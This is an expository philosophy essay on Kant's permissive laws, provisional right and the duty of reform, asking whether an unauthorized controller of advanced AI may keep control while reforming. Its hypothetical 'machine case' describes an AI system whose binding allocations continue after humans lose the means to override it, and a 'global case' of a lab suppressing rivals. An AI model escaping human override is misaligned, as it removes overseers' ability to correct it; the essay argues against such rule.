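# Kant's permissive laws and whether an unauthorized controller of advanced AI must give way to public authority

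## Kant's theory of the state, and what an unauthorized AI steward is

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) set out his theory of law and the state mainly in two late works, the short essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and the Doctrine of Right, the first half of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The Doctrine of Right is titled *The Science of Right* in an older English translation. In both works Kant argues that every state ought to become a republic. He also allows a defective constitution to stand for a time, provided those in power work toward a republican one. This is an example of what he calls a permissive law (*lex permissiva*), a prohibition that allows an otherwise forbidden act or situation under built-in conditions.

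A person, company or AI system that controls advanced AI and makes binding decisions for other people without a public mandate might want to claim the same allowance, keeping control for a time while it prepares a better arrangement. Kant never considered such a controller. He wrote about princes, peoples and states, so whether the allowance covers this case has to be inferred from his texts. How far the inference holds depends on why he thought people need a state.

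### Freedom, and a field without a registry

Kant starts from a single right that every human being has from birth, which he calls freedom. He means independence from being constrained by another person's choice, so far as everyone else can have the same independence. This right brings equality with it, since nobody may bind me to more than I may bind them to in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that Kant denied that a state may rest its power on the welfare of its citizens, because it would then treat them as children who cannot tell what is good for them. Kant considered this kind of paternal government the most despotic of all. Someone who renovates my house without asking wrongs me even if the house is better for it, but someone who gives to a fund that I may draw on or ignore does not.

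Freedom in this sense is compatible with force. If one person blocks another's rightful action, force that removes the obstacle restores freedom, so Kant concludes that every right comes with an authority to compel. The difficult question is who may use that authority.

Suppose a woman clears and fences a field in a valley that has no land registry, court or police. Under the definition that opens Kant's chapter on *Private right*, the field is rightfully hers if another person's use of it without her consent would wrong her. This claim goes beyond her innate right, which already forbids anyone to snatch an apple out of her hand, because that interferes with her body. Her ownership of the field has to hold even while she is asleep or in another valley, so by putting up the fence she lays a duty on everyone, including people she has never met. A neighbor objects that the fence cuts off the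 path he has always used to take his cattle to the river. Both are honest, and each believes the other is in the wrong.

Kant's argument applies even if both of them mean well. Each person, he writes, will do what seems right to them, and when they disagree, no judge has authority over both. If she enforces her view of the boundary or he tears down the fence, one person's private will becomes law for the other, which violates the equality that belongs to innate freedom. Neither has to respect the other's holdings, either, without some assurance that the other will show the same restraint. Only a will that binds everyone alike, with power behind it, can fix the boundary and give that assurance, and no private person has such a will.

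Kant calls the situation in the valley a state of nature, meaning a condition without common public institutions to make, judge and enforce law. A state of nature may still include families, trade, promises and even long periods of calm. Its opposite is a rightful, or civil, condition, in which public institutions secure each person's rights.

In the meantime, the woman still has a provisional right to the land she fenced, one that holds before a rightful condition exists and only in anticipation of one. Kant needs this category because if nothing could be mine even provisionally, a court would have nothing to secure, and so there would be no duty to set one up. Her claim is favored because it fits with the institutions to come. A person who is ready to enter a rightful condition may resist those who refuse to enter it and interfere with what she holds. Once the valley has a registry and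 a court, a ruling can turn her claim into a conclusive right, which public law defines and protects, but the court may also move the fence. It seems to follow that if she refused to let the surveyor in, she would give up what gave her claim its standing, though this last step is an inference from Kant's text.

Kant holds that people have an enforceable duty to leave the state of nature. Those who cannot avoid living side by side must enter a rightful condition together, and Kant says that I may require a neighbor either to join me under common law or to move out of my vicinity. I may do this even if he has not attacked me, because his lawlessness is itself a standing threat. Kant also says that people who fight in a state of nature do each other no particular injustice, since each claims only what the other claims too, but that they all do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to stay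 there. The duty extends across borders to everyone who can influence anyone else, which is why Kant adds to the law within a state a law between states and a law for humankind as a whole.

### Having a state and having a just one

Kant separates the question of whether a state exists from the question of whether it is just, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. In his view, any state comes closer to a common will than no state does, so people must obey the existing lawmaker, whatever the origin of its power. They may complain in public, but they may not overthrow it. Rebellion would make the people judge in their own dispute with the ruler, returning them to the problem they had without a state. But those who hold public power have a duty of reform, which requires them to bring defective institutions closer to a republic.

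A republic, in Kant's sense, is the ideal constitution in which citizens are free and equal and give themselves law through representatives. Kant argues that lawmaking belongs to the united will of the people because someone who decides for another could always wrong him, but nobody wrongs himself by a rule he makes for himself. Kant also requires that those who carry out the laws be different from those who make them. When one ruler does both, his private will takes the place of the public will, which Kant calls despotism.

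In *On Perpetual Peace* (Ian Johnston's 2012 translation), Kant separates the question of who holds supreme power (one person, a few, or all) from the question of how they use it, which can be republican or despotic. A king can therefore govern in a republican spirit, and Kant cites Frederick II of Prussia, who called himself the highest servant of the state. This leaves more room for unelected rulers than a modern reader might expect, and an AI company with good intentions could try to justify its own rule this way. Two of Kant's other views count against that. His finished republic has elected representatives, although he denied the vote to women, servants and many wage earners for reasons that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds weak. He also dismissed the idea that monarchy is the best constitution if the monarch is good. In *The Science of Right*, he remarks that this amounts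 to saying the best constitution is the one that produces the best ruler, which doesn't explain how to build such a constitution.

Kant judges particular laws by the original contract, which is an idea of reason rather than a historical event. A law or constitution passes the test if a whole people could rationally have consented to it, whether or not they actually do. A law that gives one class hereditary privileges fails, because people outside the class would have no reason to accept less than those inside it. A war tax with fairly distributed burdens passes even if the citizens oppose the war, since the government may have good grounds that they do not know about.

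The test presupposes that somebody already has the standing to legislate. Kant does not discuss a private person who drafts excellent rules and imposes them, but his argument about single wills seems to cover the case. Even if the rules passed the test, their author would still be one neighbor legislating for another. The author would lack public authority, which is the standing to make, judge and enforce law for everyone, held as an office and not as private property. Kant insists on this last condition in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he writes that a state is a society of human beings, which no one but the state itself may command or dispose of, and not a possession like the ground it stands on. The woman with the fence is therefore only a partial model for an AI controller. She has a provisional claim to a thing, and whether anyone can have a provisional claim to rule people is a further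 question.

Kant gives this view some support. He describes constitutions in the same terms as land, saying that until a state has become a pure republic, it can offer only provisional right within its borders. A farmer with a title deed from an absolute monarch is far better off than the woman in the valley, but is still short of a fully rightful condition. Kant plainly thought that people could live in this intermediate condition for a long time. It is much less clear whether provisional right extends to a ruler who never had public authority.

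### A duty that does not wait for consent

Political philosophers use the term natural duty of justice for a duty to support just institutions that does not rest on consent. It can therefore bind people to the state they were born in, which hardly anyone has agreed to live under. John Rawls gave the idea its best-known modern form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the duty has two parts: to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to help establish them where they are missing, at least when doing so is little burden to us. Kant does not use Rawls's term, but he holds a similar position. His essay "Theory and Practice" (1793) describes securing everyone's rights under public laws as an end that is "itself a duty" and the condition of all other external duties, and it allows people to force one another into a rightful condition. Kant's version is stricter in one way,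 because it has no exemption for when the duty is burdensome. Neither philosopher applied the duty to AI, but on either version a company could not escape it by pointing out that it never promised to submit its AI to public control.

### The unauthorized AI steward

An unauthorized AI steward is anyone who in fact controls advanced AI and thereby makes decisions that bind others, without authorization by a public process. The word "steward" is not meant as praise. A decision binds people when they have to live by it whether or not they accept it, so a firm whose customers can easily go elsewhere is not a steward merely because it sells an AI product. An unauthorized steward need not be breaking the law. A company can legally own its computers and software and still have no mandate to govern anyone. Three hypothetical cases show how much the circumstances matter.

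In the **domestic case**, the steward is a company or group inside a state whose institutions work. Suppose a company's AI system has come to run a country's electricity grid, hospital admissions and consumer credit. The board sets the system's rules and so decides who gets power in a shortage and who gets a hospital bed. Parliament meets every week and the courts are open, but parliament never gave the company this role, and the company never sought authorization.

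In the **global case**, the steward's decisions bind people in many countries who share no public authority able to govern it. For example, a laboratory might use a system far ahead of all others to stop anyone else from building a rival, and set the terms on which the rest of the world may use the system. Its home government could pass laws governing the laboratory, but that government would not represent the people affected in other countries. Kant held that states are in a state of nature toward one another, and that whatever they acquire by war stays provisional until they form a union. But he was unsure how complete a public authority the world could have. He doubted that a single government could manage a union spread over such vast regions, and recommended a voluntary congress of states that could dissolve at any time.

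In the **machine case**, the steward is an AI system that itself makes the binding decisions. For example, several governments might install a system to ration food and fuel during a war. The war then ends, but the people who could override the system have lost the means to do so, and its allocations still take effect. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant imagines the most exalted being below God, "a great Aeon", and sees no reason why he should have only the duty to obey while such a being has the right to command, if each does its duty in its own position. Kant was thinking of spirits, but applied to AI, his remark would mean that superior intelligence gives no title to rule. It does not settle whether an AI system can have duties of its own. If it cannot, any duty to restore public authority would fall on human beings, such as those who built the system or who might still find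 a way to switch it off.

Each case raises the same three questions. Does Kant's permission for rulers of defective states cover an unauthorized AI steward, when the steward never held public office? If it does, does the duty of reform require that the steward be replaced, or could the steward satisfy the duty by governing better while keeping control? And if the steward must be replaced, by when must that happen?

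## What Kant says about delaying reform

Whether an unauthorized AI steward could use Kant's permission depends on its terms. These are scattered across a remark and a long footnote near the start of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to the same essay, and a few paragraphs of the Doctrine of Right. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy of Sciences' German edition, begun in 1900, so 8:347 means page 347 of volume 8.

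### Six prohibitions, three of which can wait

Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* in the form of a treaty. It opens with six preliminary articles, which prohibit practices that hinder lasting peace (8:343–347).

| Article | What it prohibits | When states must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (8:343–344) | Peace treaties that secretly reserve grounds for a later war | At once |
| 2 (8:344) | Acquiring another state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift | Postponement possible |
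| 3 (8:345) | Standing armies | Postponement possible |
| 4 (8:345–346) | Public debt taken on for foreign conflicts | Postponement possible |
| 5 (8:346) | Forcible interference in another state's constitution or government | At once |
| 6 (8:346–347) | Assassination, poisoning and other wartime methods that make later trust impossible | At once |

In a remark after the sixth article (8:347), Kant calls articles 1, 5 and 6 strict laws. They hold whatever the circumstances, and a state that is violating one must stop immediately. Articles 2, 3 and 4 are also prohibitions, but they give rulers some latitude about when to carry them out, as long as they do not lose sight of the end that justifies the delay. Kant adds that this latitude is not an exception to the rule. A king with a standing army, for example, is under the same prohibition as everyone else and has latitude only about when to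 comply.

Kant does not say why some reforms may be delayed and others may not, but the articles suggest a reason. A prince can stop hiring poisoners at once without putting anything in their place. Waiting would also do harm, since such methods, Kant thinks, carry over from war into peacetime. By contrast, other things have come to depend on an army or an annexed province. If a king disbanded his whole army in one day while his neighbors kept theirs, he might lose his country. Article 3 allows for this danger by requiring states to abolish their armies "gradually".

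### Giving back a duchy

Kant explains the delay in any detail only for Article 2. He compares annexing a state to grafting a tree that has its own roots onto another trunk, and says that annexation contradicts the idea of the original contract. European dynasties had nevertheless been acquiring states this way for centuries, and Kant mocks their belief that even states can marry one another.

Suppose that a king's grandfather bought a small duchy from its last duke and merged it into his kingdom. Under Article 2, the king may not acquire any more states from today. He must also restore the duchy's freedom, but he may take some time to do so. If he withdrew his officials tomorrow, the duchy might have no courts, treasury or soldiers, and a stronger neighbor could take it within a month, ending the freedom he had just restored. Kant allows postponement only so that a hasty restoration does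 not defeat the purpose of the rule.

Kant says that the king may not put off restoring the duchy's freedom *ad calendas graecas*, to the Greek calends, a phrase he attributes to the emperor Augustus. The calends were the first day of the Roman month, and the Greek calendar had no such day, so a debtor who promised to pay on the Greek calends would never pay. The king therefore may not simply promise to free the duchy "when the time is right", because Kant treats such a postponement as a refusal to free it at all.

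A further reason for leniency is that when the king's grandfather bought the duchy, every state regarded purchase as a lawful way to acquire territory. Kant therefore says that the prohibition applies to how states acquire territory from now on, not to their possession of territory they already have. In the footnote to this passage, he calls such possession putative, meaning that it lacks a proper legal basis but is still honest.

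The grandfather's good faith explains why the king, unlike a thief with stolen goods, doesn't have to hand over the duchy immediately. The danger of haste determines how long he may wait, because once the duchy can stand on its own, that danger is gone and he no longer has a reason to keep it. Kant also limits the leniency to what people acquired in a state of nature, which matters a great deal for anyone who takes power inside a working state.

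### Conditions inside the prohibition

In the same footnote (8:347–348), Kant considers a doubt about whether reason can contain permissive laws. A law requires or forbids an act, while a permission leaves the act up to you. A permissive law would therefore have to require an act that nobody is required to do, which is a contradiction.

Such a law would also be empty. Suppose a parliament enacts that everyone may whistle in their own garden. If no law prohibited this before, the new statute changes nothing. Kant makes the same point two years later in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:223), where he says that morally indifferent acts need no special law. Brecher and Hirsch (2025), in *Kant on Permissive Law*, conclude that a permissive law always presupposes a prohibition. Scholars disagree about exactly what a permissive law does to the prohibition, but on this reading it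 has an effect only where an act would otherwise be wrong.

The contradiction disappears once the prohibition and the permission concern different things. The king may not acquire another duchy, but he may for now keep the one he has.

Kant then criticizes the way legislators usually attach permissions to a prohibition. They forbid something and then add a list of exceptions that could go on "indefinitely", because they find the exceptions as cases happen to come up and have no principle that would tell them where to stop. Kant wants the prohibition itself to include the conditions that limit it.

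The difference is easier to see in two versions of a rule about annexed states, neither of which is Kant's own wording:

- No state may hold another state, except (1) duchies bought before 1750, (2) provinces on a threatened frontier, and (3) islands without courts.
- No state may withhold another state's freedom for longer than it takes to restore that freedom safely.

Under the version with exceptions, the king can keep his duchy forever if it is on the list. If it isn't, a powerful king might get a fourth exception added. Under the version with a built-in condition, he has to keep asking whether he can restore the duchy safely. As soon as he can, the permission lapses without anyone having to repeal it.

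Kant compares a rule of this second type to a mathematical formula, and he thinks that only such formulas can give us laws that hold in all cases, not just most. Count Windischgrätz, an Austrian nobleman, had offered a prize for a way of drafting property contracts that would leave no room for lawsuits, and Kant regrets that people gave up on the problem so quickly. He may be aiming too high, since people can also argue in court about the word "safely", but his complaint about open-ended lists does not depend on finding a perfect formula.

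Brecher and Hirsch infer from this structure that the reason for a prohibition also limits the permission it contains, a point Kant leaves implicit. Article 2 protects the freedom of states, so it cannot permit a delay that would permanently end a state's freedom.

Brecher and Hirsch also compare Kant with Gottfried Achenwall and Alexander Baumgarten, whose textbooks he used for his lectures. For Achenwall and Baumgarten, a permissive law lets one person act and forbids everyone else to hinder that person. For Kant, the prohibition and the permission apply to the same agent, who must generally refrain but may act under certain conditions. Other people's duty not to interfere then follows from the permission. According to Brecher and Hirsch, other states may not force the king to free the duchy immediately, and he may resist them if they try. So an AI steward that met Kant's conditions might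 be able to claim that others would wrong it by taking control away too early.

### Ripeness and the fear of anarchy

In the appendix (8:372), Kant extends this reasoning from annexed states to a state's own constitution. He contrasts the moral politician, who practices political prudence only in ways compatible with morality, with the political moralist, who invents a morality that suits the statesman. When an unforeseeable defect turns up in the constitution, the moral politician regards it as a duty, above all for heads of state, to correct the defect as soon as possible, even if this requires sacrifices from them.

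"As soon as possible" allows for delay. Kant thinks it would be absurd to demand that a ruler break up the existing union before a better constitution is ready to replace it. In a note at 8:373, he explains that any lawful constitution, even one that conforms to right only to a small degree, is better than none. For example, if a king closes the royal courts in May and the assembly that is to create new ones first meets in October, the country has no courts that summer and is therefore in a state of nature.

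Kant says that a hasty reform would lead to anarchy. Brecher and Hirsch think he probably had in mind Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands until 1790. Joseph had imposed sweeping reforms by decree, faced a revolt in the Austrian Netherlands and unrest in Hungary, and withdrew most of his Hungarian reforms a few weeks before he died. His case only partly supports Kant's warning. Hungary did not fall into a state of nature, but Joseph lost many of his reforms because he had rushed them.

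Kant mentions two other reasons for waiting. A state need not give up even a despotic constitution while it risks being conquered by other states, because despotism can make it stronger against them (8:373). A ruler may also keep power until the people gradually become capable of making their own laws. Kant thinks they are capable of this when the mere idea of the law's authority moves them as if it were a physical force (8:372). In the meantime, the ruler can govern in a republican spirit.

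This last ground is the easiest to abuse, since a ruler can always say that the people are not ready. Kant attacks politicians who defend unlawful principles by claiming that human nature is incapable of the good that reason demands, and says that they only make improvement impossible (8:373). He adds that such a theory itself brings about the evil it predicts (8:378). People whom a government treats as machines will have little chance to show that they can govern themselves. Kant is milder about reformers who move too fast, and expects experience to gradually teach them better. He offers no test for distinguishing an honest judgment that the people are unready from an excuse.

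In the note at 8:373, Kant applies the term "permissive law" to constitutions. Such laws allow a ruler to leave in place a condition of public right "tainted with injustice" until it has become ripe by itself for a complete change, or until peaceful means have brought it closer to ripeness. Kant does not define ripeness, but given the danger that worries him, a condition seems to be ripe when it can be reformed without a collapse into lawlessness.

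In the rest of the note, Kant says that political wisdom makes it a duty to pursue reforms, in line with the ideal of public right, as far as existing circumstances permit. This counts against a ruler simply waiting, even though things can ripen by themselves. In his essays on history and politics, Kant expected an enlightened monarch to carry out much of this reform. The monarch would protect freedom of the press, promote public education or at least not hamper it, and gradually hand over decisions on war and taxation to representatives. Measures like these can make people more capable of self-government, so a ruler can help bring about the ripeness he is waiting for.

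Kant wrote this note six years after the French Revolution began, and in it he also tells rulers how to respond to revolutions. They should treat a revolution as a call for thorough reform, not as an excuse for greater oppression. If a revolution against a bad constitution produces a better one, Kant says nobody may lead the people back to the old one, even though the revolutionaries acted wrongly and the old government could rightly have punished them (8:372–373). He therefore permits rulers to delay reform only because the likely alternative to the old order is no order, not because he is attached to existing constitutions. That reason no longer applies once a more lawful constitution is in force.

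### "Gradually and continuously"

The Doctrine of Right states the duty of reform more strictly. Kant distinguishes the letter of the original contract from its spirit (6:340, quoted here from *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an older English translation). The letter is the form of the state, meaning who holds supreme power. An old form may remain for as long as people are used to thinking that the state cannot work without it. The spirit obliges whoever holds the constituting power (the power to shape the constitution) to govern in a way that fits the idea of the original contract. If they can't do so at once, they must change the way they govern "gradually and continuously" until it works like a pure republic.

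The word "continuously" adds to *Toward Perpetual Peace* the requirement that reform keep going. A king who carried out one reform in his first year and none in the next thirty would not meet it, although he would have moved gradually. Kant also expects reform to reach the letter of the constitution eventually, when the old forms dissolve into one in which the law itself rules and no longer depends on a particular person.

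Still, the ruler may not impose a new form whenever he likes. Kant says in the same section that a sovereign who decided on his own to turn the state into a democracy might wrong the people, because they might detest that form and prefer another. This worry is different from anarchy, since even a peaceful reform can be wrong if one person chooses the new constitution for everybody else.

Near the end of the book (6:355), Kant again recommends gradual reform over sudden overthrow. In an appendix he added in 1798 (6:372), he says a state should remove its defects by reforming itself, because otherwise a good constitution could come about only by blind accident. Since subjects may not rebel, only the ruler can carry out the reform, and a ruler who does nothing blocks the one route Kant leaves open.

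### Four conditions for a justified delay

Kant never lists the conditions under which a ruler may delay a reform. The following list puts together what he says in these passages:

1. A real prohibition applies to the arrangement. If nothing is wrong with it, there is nothing to postpone. The prohibition must also be one that allows for delay, unlike the one on assassins.
2. Nobody can safely remove the defect now. Haste would have to defeat the purpose of the prohibition, for example by leaving people without any courts or by exposing the state to conquest. It is not enough that the reform would be costly for the ruler, since Kant expects rulers to make sacrifices.
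3. The ruler keeps the aim in view. He accepts that the arrangement has to end, and he does not put the end off to a date that never comes.
4. Steps toward that end are under way. The ruler does what circumstances allow, and he keeps doing it.

The first three conditions have clear support in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. The fourth is more open to dispute. At 8:372, Kant says that the least one can demand of a ruler is wholehearted acceptance that the change is necessary, which could be read to mean that a sincere intention is enough. The stricter reading, on which the ruler must also act, is more plausible. Kant says in the same sentence that the purpose of this acceptance is for the ruler to constantly pursue the best constitution, and the duty to pursue reforms at 8:373 and the word "continuously" at 6:340 also support this reading. The steps may still be small, since a king who expects an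 invasion next spring may be able to do little more than train judges.

The second and fourth conditions also affect each other. If the danger that justifies the delay is that the people lack experience in governing themselves, the steps should include giving them some. A ruler who closes the schools and bans the newspapers prolongs that danger, so he can't easily cite it as his reason for waiting. Kant wrote only about rulers, but the same seems to apply to an AI company that calls the public too poorly informed to govern its systems while refusing to disclose how they work.

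### The case of hereditary nobility

Kant discusses abolishing hereditary nobility, among other reforms. France had done so in 1790, but when he wrote, noble landowners in Prussia still ran local courts and policed the peasants on their estates.

The first condition holds, since hereditary privileges fail the test of the original contract. In a note at 8:350–351, Kant adds that rank given at birth precedes merit, and nobody can be sure that the merit will follow. He contrasts hereditary rank, which stays with a person like property, with the rank of a high magistrate, which has to be earned and belongs to the office. When magistrates resign, they give up their rank and return to the people.

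In the appendix of 1798 (6:369–370), also translated in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant nevertheless says that a nobility under a monarchical constitution may be permissible for a certain time, and that circumstances may even make it necessary. He does not name the circumstances. The Prussian estate courts are a possible example. If the king abolished all the powers of the nobility at once, many villages would have no judge. This would satisfy the second condition until royal judges were in place in those districts. The splendor that noble families bring to the king's court would not satisfy it, because nobody would lose the protection of the law without that splendor.

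On the third condition, Kant denies that anyone can establish such a class for all time. The head of state has the right to abolish its privileges entirely, and the nobles cannot complain that he is taking what is theirs. Kant regards them as a temporary corporation authorized by the state. He says much the same about hospitals, churches and schools founded to last forever, since the state may change them when circumstances change.

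A few pages earlier, in discussing property, Kant calls it absurd to suppose that a wrong could become a right by going on for long enough. A noble family would be making a similar argument if it defended its privileges by saying it had held them for four hundred years. But Kant does consider people who have relied on an old arrangement. When the state takes back church land, the people who hold it may claim compensation for what they would have received during their lifetimes. He does not say whether nobles could claim something similar.

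Nobility is an easier case than a despotic constitution in one respect, because the king who abolishes it gives up other people's privileges and keeps his own position. The example doesn't show how the four conditions work when the person who must carry out the reform is the one whose power is in question.

Earlier in the Doctrine of Right (6:329), Kant describes a step that would meet the fourth condition. The state can let noble positions lapse as they become vacant, and leave the titles alone until public opinion no longer recognizes a class between the sovereign and the people. This takes nothing from current officeholders, and the number of noble officeholders falls every year. A king who kept giving vacant posts to noblemen's sons because of their birth would fail the fourth condition, however sincerely he condemned hereditary rank.

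## How scholars read the permission

A king who keeps giving vacant offices to noblemen's sons no longer meets Kant's conditions for delaying reform. How this changes his position depends on what the permission gave him. Kant scholars have defended three descriptions of what he was doing while he was reforming: committing a wrong that nobody could hold against him, using a power that the law had given him, or doing nothing wrong. Much of their argument is about property, because in the Doctrine of Right Kant applies the term "permissive law" to private owners.

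### First acquisition of land

The woman who fenced a field in a valley without courts has put all her neighbors under a duty to keep off it, although her innate right does not cover the field and her choice alone cannot be a law for them.

Kant's solution is a postulate, a basic principle that practical reason adds to the concept of right (6:246–247). According to this postulate, it must be possible for people to own any external object they are able to use, because a rule that made usable things impossible to own would be contrary to right. Kant says we can call the postulate a permissive law, which authorizes us to put others under an obligation that the concept of right alone could not produce.

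In §16 (6:267), Kant applies the idea to land. Martin Brecher, who wrote the chapter *Kant on Permissive Law* for a volume he edited with Philipp-Alexander Hirsch, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. By the postulate, it must be possible to own land.
2. Nobody starts out owning any, so at some point someone must acquire land that has no previous owner.
3. She can't acquire it by contract, since a contract only passes on what another person already owns. She has to do it by her own act.
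4. Reason must therefore allow her to acquire land this way, even though only the united will of everyone can properly determine who owns what.

Kant says that the first occupant has the "favor" of a permissive law. Her claim has to conform to the idea of a united will, and the favor lasts only until others are willing to set up a rightful condition with her. She may keep her neighbors off the field she occupies for as long as they refuse, but once they agree, she has to take the dispute over it to the new court.

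### A wrong that reason tolerates

In a 1982 essay, the German Kant scholar Reinhard Brandt gave the interpretation that became the common view. On his reading, the woman's fence infringes her neighbor's freedom. The permissive law allows the infringement for a time because people cannot otherwise reach a condition in which their rights are secure. It also stops the neighbor from enforcing his rightful claim against her in the meantime.

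*A Kantian Argument for Sustainable Property Use* (Lo Re 2022) quotes Brandt's claim that every existing property right is void in itself, because it originated in lawless force, and that only its relation to the future saves it. On Brandt's account, the legal order that a title helps to bring about justifies the title. A past purchase or inheritance, which owners usually cite, is not enough, because any title traced back far enough begins with someone who fenced off land without legal authority.

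The political philosopher Katrin Flikschuh adopted this reading in *Kant and Modern Political Philosophy* (2000), where she says that permissive laws provisionally authorize acts that are, strictly speaking, prohibited. In Flikschuh's account, when the woman fences her field, she acknowledges that she owes everyone else the same restraint with regard to their fields. The permission's authority comes from reason, not from her private will, so she must act within reason's constraints. Her act is provisionally rightful only as long as she does it in anticipation of, and preparation for, a rightful condition.

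This reading fits Kant's remarks on constitutions particularly well. He writes that permissive laws let a condition "tainted with injustice" continue (8:373), and he never suggests that the permission removes the taint. The reading also makes sense of the king's duty to free the duchy his grandfather bought, since it would be hard to see why he must give it back if there were nothing wrong with his holding it. Several later scholars therefore take a similar view. Christoph Horn, for example, thinks that a permissive law lets someone violate the general law protecting external freedom, on the grounds that he has the idea of right on his side.

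A passage in the Doctrine of Right seems to rule out this kind of bargain. At 6:236, Kant lists a duty to wrong nobody, even if we must shun all society to avoid doing so. If the duty holds even then, our need for a civil society can't excuse a wrong.

The passage seems to count against Brandt's account of property. One could reply that Kant immediately goes on to tell people who cannot avoid one another to enter a society in which each can keep what is theirs, and that the woman and her neighbor seem to be in this position. But this shows only that she must go to court with him, not that she may wrong him until the court opens.

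The objection applies less clearly to constitutions. The woman could leave her neighbor alone by giving up the field, but a king who has inherited a bad constitution can't stop wronging his subjects by walking away, because that would leave them without any law. If every course open to him wrongs someone, it is at least not absurd to say that reason tolerates the smaller wrong. Those who reject Brandt's reading need a different description of what the king is doing.

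### A power to bind others

Joachim Hruschka, a German legal scholar, proposed an alternative in a 2004 article and developed it further with B. Sharon Byrd. They rely on a distinction between rules that forbid or allow conduct and rules that confer legal powers. Suppose a man writes on paper that his house will go to his niece when he dies. In a country without a law of wills, he has done nothing forbidden, but the paper has no legal effect. A law of wills would give him the power to change who will own the house.

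Hruschka thinks the permissive law in the Doctrine of Right works the same way. Without it, the woman would do no wrong by fencing the field, but her fence would not oblige anyone to stay out. Vujeva writes in *Kant's Idea of the Permissive Law* that, on Hruschka's view, such acts would be legally impossible without the law, not forbidden. The law makes them possible by giving the first occupant the power to create a duty for everyone else.

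Hruschka's best evidence is the sentence in which Kant first calls the postulate a permissive law (6:247), because Kant speaks there of an authorization to put others under an obligation. Brandt's reading has difficulty explaining this authorization, since tolerating a wrong is different from giving it legal effects. If a landlord tolerates a tenant's noisy parties, the other tenants do not acquire a duty to put up with them. Toleration alone therefore does not explain why the neighbor has to respect the fence.

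Byrd and Hruschka (2012), in *The permissive law in the Doctrine of Right*, argue that other scholars have missed this because Kant uses "permitted" in two senses. In the broad sense, an act is permitted if it violates no obligation, so even paying a debt is permitted. In the narrow sense, an act is "merely permitted" if it is neither commanded nor forbidden, like taking a walk. Byrd and Hruschka think Kant uses the broad sense in *Toward Perpetual Peace* and the narrow sense in the Doctrine of Right. On their reading, a permissive law in *Toward Perpetual Peace* resembles a justification for an otherwise prohibited act, as self-defense can justify a blow.

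Hruschka therefore largely agrees with Brandt about the king's duchy and disagrees with him about the woman's field. Anyone who uses the power-conferring reading to defend a government has to deal with this limit, since Kant's permission for defective constitutions is in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. The legal philosopher Jacob Weinrib also finds a difference between the two works but, as Vujeva reports, no conflict. He thinks Kant deals with public right in *Toward Perpetual Peace* and private right in the Doctrine of Right.

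#### The dispute over "nicht allemal"

Part of Hruschka's case depends on two German words, *nicht allemal*, in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:223). Kant asks whether any acts are morally indifferent, and whether we would need permissive laws to explain why people are free to do them or not. If so, he says, the authorization would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent act, because such an act would require no special law.

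Hruschka takes the words to mean "not always", as does Mary Gregor in her widely used English translation. On this reading, some permissive laws could concern indifferent acts, and the law about acquiring land could be one of them. Brecher takes the words to mean "certainly not", in which case no permissive law would concern indifferent acts.

Kant's usage favors Hruschka's reading, since Kant uses the same expression to mean "not always" in two other places in the same introduction (6:211 and 6:219). Brecher cites two German dictionaries for the other meaning, but these appeared in 1833 and 1854, decades after Kant wrote.

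The rest of the passage favors Brecher. Kant answers as he does because indifferent acts need no special law, and this reason applies to all of them. To avoid this problem, Hruschka distinguishes indifferent acts, which need no law, from acts of "mere discretion" (*res merae facultatis*), which do. But Kant lists the two terms side by side as if they meant the same thing. Elsewhere he uses "mere discretion" for a people's choice between herding and farming (6:266), which hardly requires a special law. "Certainly not" therefore seems the better translation, despite Kant's usage elsewhere.

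The translation only partly settles how to read the permission. Even if "not always" is correct, Kant hasn't said that acquiring land is an indifferent act. "Certainly not" would rule out Hruschka's reading but not Brandt's, because Brandt also thinks a permissive law presupposes a prohibition.

#### How much the first occupant gets

A more serious difficulty for Hruschka and Byrd is that fencing land does not look like an indifferent act. Unlike a walk, which changes nothing for other people, a fence takes away a path the neighbor was free to use. Brecher argues that without the postulate, the woman would wrong her neighbor by keeping him off land she isn't physically holding. If Brecher is right, the act was forbidden before the permissive law applied to it.

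As Lo Re notes, Hruschka also concedes that Kant makes an exception to the ban on coercion when people force one another to leave the state of nature. Hruschka merely declines to call this exception a permissive law.

The power-conferring reading also affects what a state may do later. Vujeva (2025), in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will*, reads Byrd and Hruschka as holding that people properly acquire property before there is a state, and that the state then only protects it. This is close to John Locke's view that property rights exist before government. On this reading, a court in the valley would have much less freedom to move the fence than if the woman had only a provisional claim.

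An AI laboratory could extend Hruschka's view, though he did not do so himself, and argue that being the first to build a very powerful system gives it a first occupant's power to bind others. The woman's power obliges people to keep off her field. A similar power might oblige people to keep out of the laboratory's computers, but it would not oblige them to follow the laboratory's decisions about who gets electricity or medical care.

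### Doubts about the concept

*Permissive Natural Law and Property* (Tierney, 2001) traces the idea of permissive natural law from Gratian, a twelfth-century scholar of church law, to Kant. Tierney remarks that readers have found difficulties in Kant's theory of property since it appeared, and that many of these difficulties concern permissive law. He thinks the trouble lies in the concept itself, because Kant uses it for incompatible purposes. For instance, Kant wanted a theory that set aside all conditions of space and time, yet the woman's claim to the field depends on her having reached it first.

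Vujeva lists several conflicts in what Kant says about property, some of which Tierney had also discussed:

| Kant says that... | But he also says that... |
|---|---|
| Property before the state is a real right, which others must respect | Nobody has to refrain from taking what another possesses (6:307) |
| People first acquire things by their own individual act (6:258, 6:263) | One person's choice cannot oblige others (6:261, 6:264) |
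| The state only secures what people already have (6:256) | Public law determines what belongs to each person (6:312) |
| Property becomes conclusive in a state | It becomes conclusive only in a universal union of states (6:350) |

If Kant can't resolve these conflicts, it would be unwise to build much on the permission, whether for kings or for AI companies. Some of the conflicts look milder in context. At 6:307, for example, Kant is talking about a possessor who gives others no assurance of equal restraint. A woman who offers to take the dispute to a court has given at least some assurance, so her neighbor can't use this passage to justify ignoring her fence. The conflict between the second pair of statements is the hardest to remove, and the one the postulate was supposed to deal with.

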